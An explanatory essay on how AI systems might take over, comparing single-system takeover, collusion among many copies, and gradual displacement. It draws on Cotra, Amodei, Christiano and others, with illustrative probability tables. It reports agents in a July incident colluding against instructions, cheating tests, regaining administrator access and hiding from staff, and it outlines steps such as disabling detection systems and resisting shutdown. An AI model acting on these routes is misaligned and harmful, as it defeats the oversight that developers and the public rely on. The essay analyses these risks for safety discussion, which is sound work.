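Suppose training an AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and running each copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the same amount of computation could run roughly 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million. That many copies could do research, earn money, break into computers and recruit human helpers, even if none of them were a genius.

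The total number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. If each needed a hundred times as much, there would be about three million. A developer would also want some of its machines for experiments and customers. *AI 2027* assumes 300,000 copies of Agent-4, though each thinks much faster than a person.

Having many agents helps most when only one needs to succeed and the rest can then use what it found. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1% chance a day of finding a way into a company, the chance that at least one succeeds that day is 63%. In July a single agent found working credentials, and hundreds of others joined in. Having many agents helps much less with problems that take exceptional insight, just as a thousand average chess players voting on each move don't play as well as a grandmaster.

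The copies would also be vulnerable at first, because they would all run in data centres that people own and can disconnect. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on the copies getting hold of safer hardware or controlling the people who could switch them off. It also depends on the copies sharing a goal, because several hundred million copies with different goals would be a large workforce with little reason to act together against people.

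If the copies shared a goal, they would count as one system by the tests that apply to Agent-4. But when comparing how capable each AI has to be, it makes sense to count them under collusion. Like colluding agents, they rely on numbers and access, and no copy has to make a sudden jump in ability.

### The three routes compared

| | Single-system takeover | Collusion | Gradual displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
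| Ability each AI needs | Far above any person's, unless it starts with a great deal of access | About that of a skilled person, or less in important positions | Enough to replace people in most roles, but no skill at seizing power |
| What people have automated | Possibly very little | AI research, computer security and some essential services | Most of the economy and government |
| Time | Days to months | Days to years | Years to decades |
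| Cooperation among AI systems | None | Close, and hidden until late | None, and the systems may compete |
| Human errors | One or two, such as building and releasing the system | Several, such as giving similar agents wide access and letting them check one another | Many, repeated for years by companies and governments |
| Expected warning | Little or none | Small or failed plots, if people detect them | Plenty, though much of it is ambiguous |

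Gradual displacement is hard to rank because it needs a different kind of ability. Martin judged that Part I of *What failure looks like* requires effectively no ability to take over, since people keep handing over power and no system has to seize it. A port could replace its staff with AI that schedules ships, answers customers and fills in customs forms slightly worse than people do, at a tenth of the cost. None of those systems could capture a port from outside, but displacement needs AI of this kind in nearly every occupation, including management, policing and government.

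AI has become useful for more kinds of work very quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports figures that Christiano gave in a lecture, from a Center for AI Safety test using freelance jobs of about ten hours. AI systems completed around 40% of the jobs acceptably by November 2026, up from under 2% a year earlier. They still failed to complete most of the jobs acceptably, and freelance projects include little of what police officers, electricians or ministers do.

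Even AI that could do all these jobs would not replace people at once. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks delay the economic effects of more capable AI. He expects these effects to take decades, not months or years. He also thinks people have a good deal of collective power over how they use the technology.

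If Narayanan is right about the pace, displacement could begin with less capable AI than the other routes but finish much later. Suppose displacement takes twenty years, while AI goes from human level to far beyond it in three. Most of the displacement would then involve AI much more capable than people, and a single-system takeover or collusion among agents might happen first.

Collusion therefore looks like the route by which the least capable individual agents could seize power. It still depends heavily on people having given the agents access, and it requires the agents to share a goal.

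### An example with invented probabilities

The route that needs the least capable AI may not be the most likely one. The example below uses invented figures for a period when the best AI is about as capable as a skilled person. Each figure applies only if the earlier conditions in its row hold.

| Route | Motive or precondition | Opportunity | People fail to stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
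| Collusion | 20%: many agents share a goal opposed to their operators' | 30%: they have the access they need | 10% | 0.6% |
| Gradual displacement | 10%: AI can replace people in most roles | 50%: companies and governments replace them | 10% | 0.5% |
| Single-system takeover | 20%: the system wants power | 1%: it gains a decisive lead | 50% | 0.1% |

On these figures, collusion is slightly more likely than displacement. Single-system takeover is the least likely because the system would have to gain a decisive lead while it was still near human level. People would be less likely to stop a system that had such a lead, but gaining one is too unlikely for this to change the ranking.

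The order changes easily. Collusion drops below displacement if the chance of a shared motive is less than about 17% instead of 20%, and if that chance is 5%, collusion falls to 0.15%. A single system would match collusion if its chance of a decisive lead were 6% instead of 1%. Nobody can currently measure any of these inputs well enough to tell such values apart.

The July attack is mostly evidence about the motive for collusion. It showed that copies of a model will cooperate against instructions, which is a reason to raise the figure. But the agents wanted to pass a test, which is a much weaker motive than the one in the example, which has to be strong enough to sustain a takeover. Someone who thinks later models will usually have similarly limited aims could reasonably choose 5% or less.

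The three results can't simply be added, because the routes affect one another. If people have already replaced most staff at power companies and ministries with AI, colluding agents are more likely to have the access they need. If the chance of access rises from 30% to 60%, the figure for collusion doubles to 1.2%.

### Cotra's path from a rogue deployment

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, wrote in late August 2026 that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, starting from the cheating that developers had made public six months earlier. In those cases, single agents edited tests or opened files of answers. She thought another jump of the same size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to maintain a *rogue deployment*, in which AI agents run on a company's computers without its knowledge or supervision.

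Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months. She then explained in an addition to the post that the six months apply only to the first step. She thinks the leading agents will probably be able to set up such a deployment by then. She gives no dates for the other steps.

| Step | Closest evidence so far | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents set up a rogue deployment in an AI company | The July agents used a message board for days, and later agents regained administrator access | Tracking what every machine is running |
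| They disable the systems that should detect them | Small tests of altering their own records | Monitoring on separate machines, with a different model |
| Newer models join them and expand the deployment | Other agents rediscovered the message board and reused earlier work | New models with different goals |
| The company hands over its operations, so the group controls future AI | Companies increasingly use AI for their own research | People who still understand and direct the work |
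| Governments and armies depend on the same AI, and the group seizes power | None | Several suppliers, and weapons that need human approval |

There is evidence for the early steps. The July agents did not try hard to hide from OpenAI's staff, yet the company took days to connect the attack to its own agents. Cotra worries that later agents will hide better, so people may not get another warning this clear.

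The evidence for the later steps is weaker. Agents pursuing a high score might set up a rogue deployment, get the score and stop. To continue, they would need a reason to protect the deployment after the test ended, and each newer model would need a reason to join. Copies of one model may cooperate easily, but a successor with different training could report the group or try to replace it.

The later steps also involve much more capable AI. In Cotra's account, the agents bring newer models into the group, and those models do most of the expanding. Her path could therefore start with AI near human level and end with AI far above it. The account shows how access can make up for missing ability at the beginning, but it isn't evidence that today's agents could complete a takeover.

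### Amodei's botnet warning

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar date for a different event. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted by IBTimes UK, he imagined a group of agents that behaved as badly as those in July but were more capable. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

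That would be an enormous crime, but the cost is under 1% of the world's annual output. Amodei's warning is about damage. Hijacked computers don't give an AI control of courts, armies or elections, though they could help it towards a takeover by giving it money and computing power outside its developer's reach.

Security experts have doubted that anyone could hijack the whole internet, because so many separate organisations run it and a botnet of that size would need large resources. *Is AI becoming feral?*, by Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that "fears of AI-induced cyber-Armageddon are overdone". The paper agrees that disaster is not inevitable, but argues that the way the July agents coordinated creates new and serious uncertainty.

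The doubts apply most strongly to the word "entire". Agents could do great harm by disrupting a few companies that both banks and airlines rely on, as IBTimes UK points out. For a takeover, "persistent" matters more than "entire". People normally regain control of a hijacked machine by disconnecting it and reinstalling its software. The botnet would have to spread faster than people could clean the machines, or hide in the systems they used to clean them.

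### Christiano's three-year warning

Christiano's warnings attracted particular attention because he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He said these figures expressed his beliefs and did not claim to have a model that could produce precise estimates.

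On 9 November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (transcript in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that even the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought the chance of takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expected developers to be more careful than that, but still called the risk exceptionally high.

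A week later, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk for the next year was more like 10% than 1%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. This may not be a rise from September's 4%, although the headline makes it sound like one, because 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%, so 4% was already closer to 10% in ratio terms. He had become more worried in the meantime, though. Infobae reports that he had raised from about a half to two-thirds his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating, based on data in which he had little confidence.

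He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and put the risk of takeover at significantly more than 10% if they take no precautions that slow them much. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, its probability is one-third multiplied by the chance that superintelligence then takes over in the time left. That second chance has to exceed 30% for the risk to exceed 10%. Someone who accepts the 30% figure but thinks superintelligence has only a 3% chance of arriving within the year would put the risk at about 1%.

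Most of the short-term risk Christiano describes therefore seems to depend on AI improving itself very rapidly. He is not forecasting that AI near human level will take over. In September he expected full automation of AI research to take from several months to several years, and thought it might then produce superintelligence within another six months. Outsiders can't check some of the evidence for this speed. Christiano said three METR researchers spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results.

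Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety and security committee, combines the routes in his account of the takeover itself. The introduction to his lectures describes the July attack as following almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents in that attack did not see people as obstacles to overcome or aim to take full control. Christiano described how a group of AI systems that did both might take over one company, spread across the internet, capture other organisations and recruit people to its side.

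thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the argument plausible but identifies this snowballing as the step that many people will doubt. An AI that has taken over its grading system could collect its reward and lose interest. It could decide that going further was too risky, or people could notice while they were still able to reverse the damage. Christiano's reply would be that an AI might have to keep people from undoing what it had done, and that each thing it captured to protect itself would need protecting too. This is instrumental convergence again, and it works only if the AI cares about the result for long enough.

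Switching the systems off might not be simple either. Christiano pointed out in his second lecture that many people would have to agree to a shutdown (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). Anyone who stopped using AI would be at a disadvantage against rivals who kept using it, and the AI could interfere with attempts to agree.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues for examining the paths to catastrophe and the mathematics behind precise-looking estimates. That is fair, and Christiano himself said in Toronto that there is no quantitative model to produce a number. The essay is less convincing when it relies on the claim that agents don't act of their own volition, because an AI doesn't need consciousness or free will to copy itself, lie to a monitor or take over a machine.

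### Whether AI could seize anything physical

One objection to all the short-term forecasts is that AI may have few ways to gain physical power that soon. A reader of Cotra's post listed possible ways, including superhuman nanotechnology, extraordinary persuasion, a sudden coup by robots, biological or nuclear weapons, and an industrial base of its own. The reader thought most of them would be out of reach for the next six months. Another reader suspected that nuclear weapons were the most likely means, but didn't explain how agents would get them.

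Events so far support the objection. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a Hindustan Times summit that OpenAI had lost control of a big part of its computing infrastructure in July. But he added that such incidents had so far happened in cyberspace, and he gave financial markets as an example of where they might happen next. If an AI takes control of a company's servers, people can still cut the power to them.

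Carl Shulman has argued that AI might gain physical power without building an army. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people can outline a takeover without predicting every move, just as they know that a strong chess player builds up a good position and later uses it to capture pieces. He named hacking, control of robotic equipment and bargaining with human factions as possible channels. Bargaining needs no new technology. A government losing a war might give an AI control of its drones in return for help, much as declining rulers once hired foreign troops.

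The objection assumes that AI has to take physical power from people, but people could also grant it. Granting it takes time, because armed forces have to buy automated weapons, test them and trust them with important decisions, so the objection is weaker over several years than over six months. People who refused to grant this power would keep a strong defence against AI near human level.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and help people make biological weapons. But according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, he sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out. In the same report, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Both could be right, since ten years leaves much more time for AI to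 improve and for people to automate weapons and factories. Marcus was also talking only about extinction, and people could lose power without dying out.

The lack of robots and weapons is a much smaller obstacle to gradual displacement. If a port's owners buy automated cranes, gates and patrol boats, they give AI control of the equipment themselves. They could still send someone to disconnect it, as long as they can manage without the cargo and still have staff who know how.
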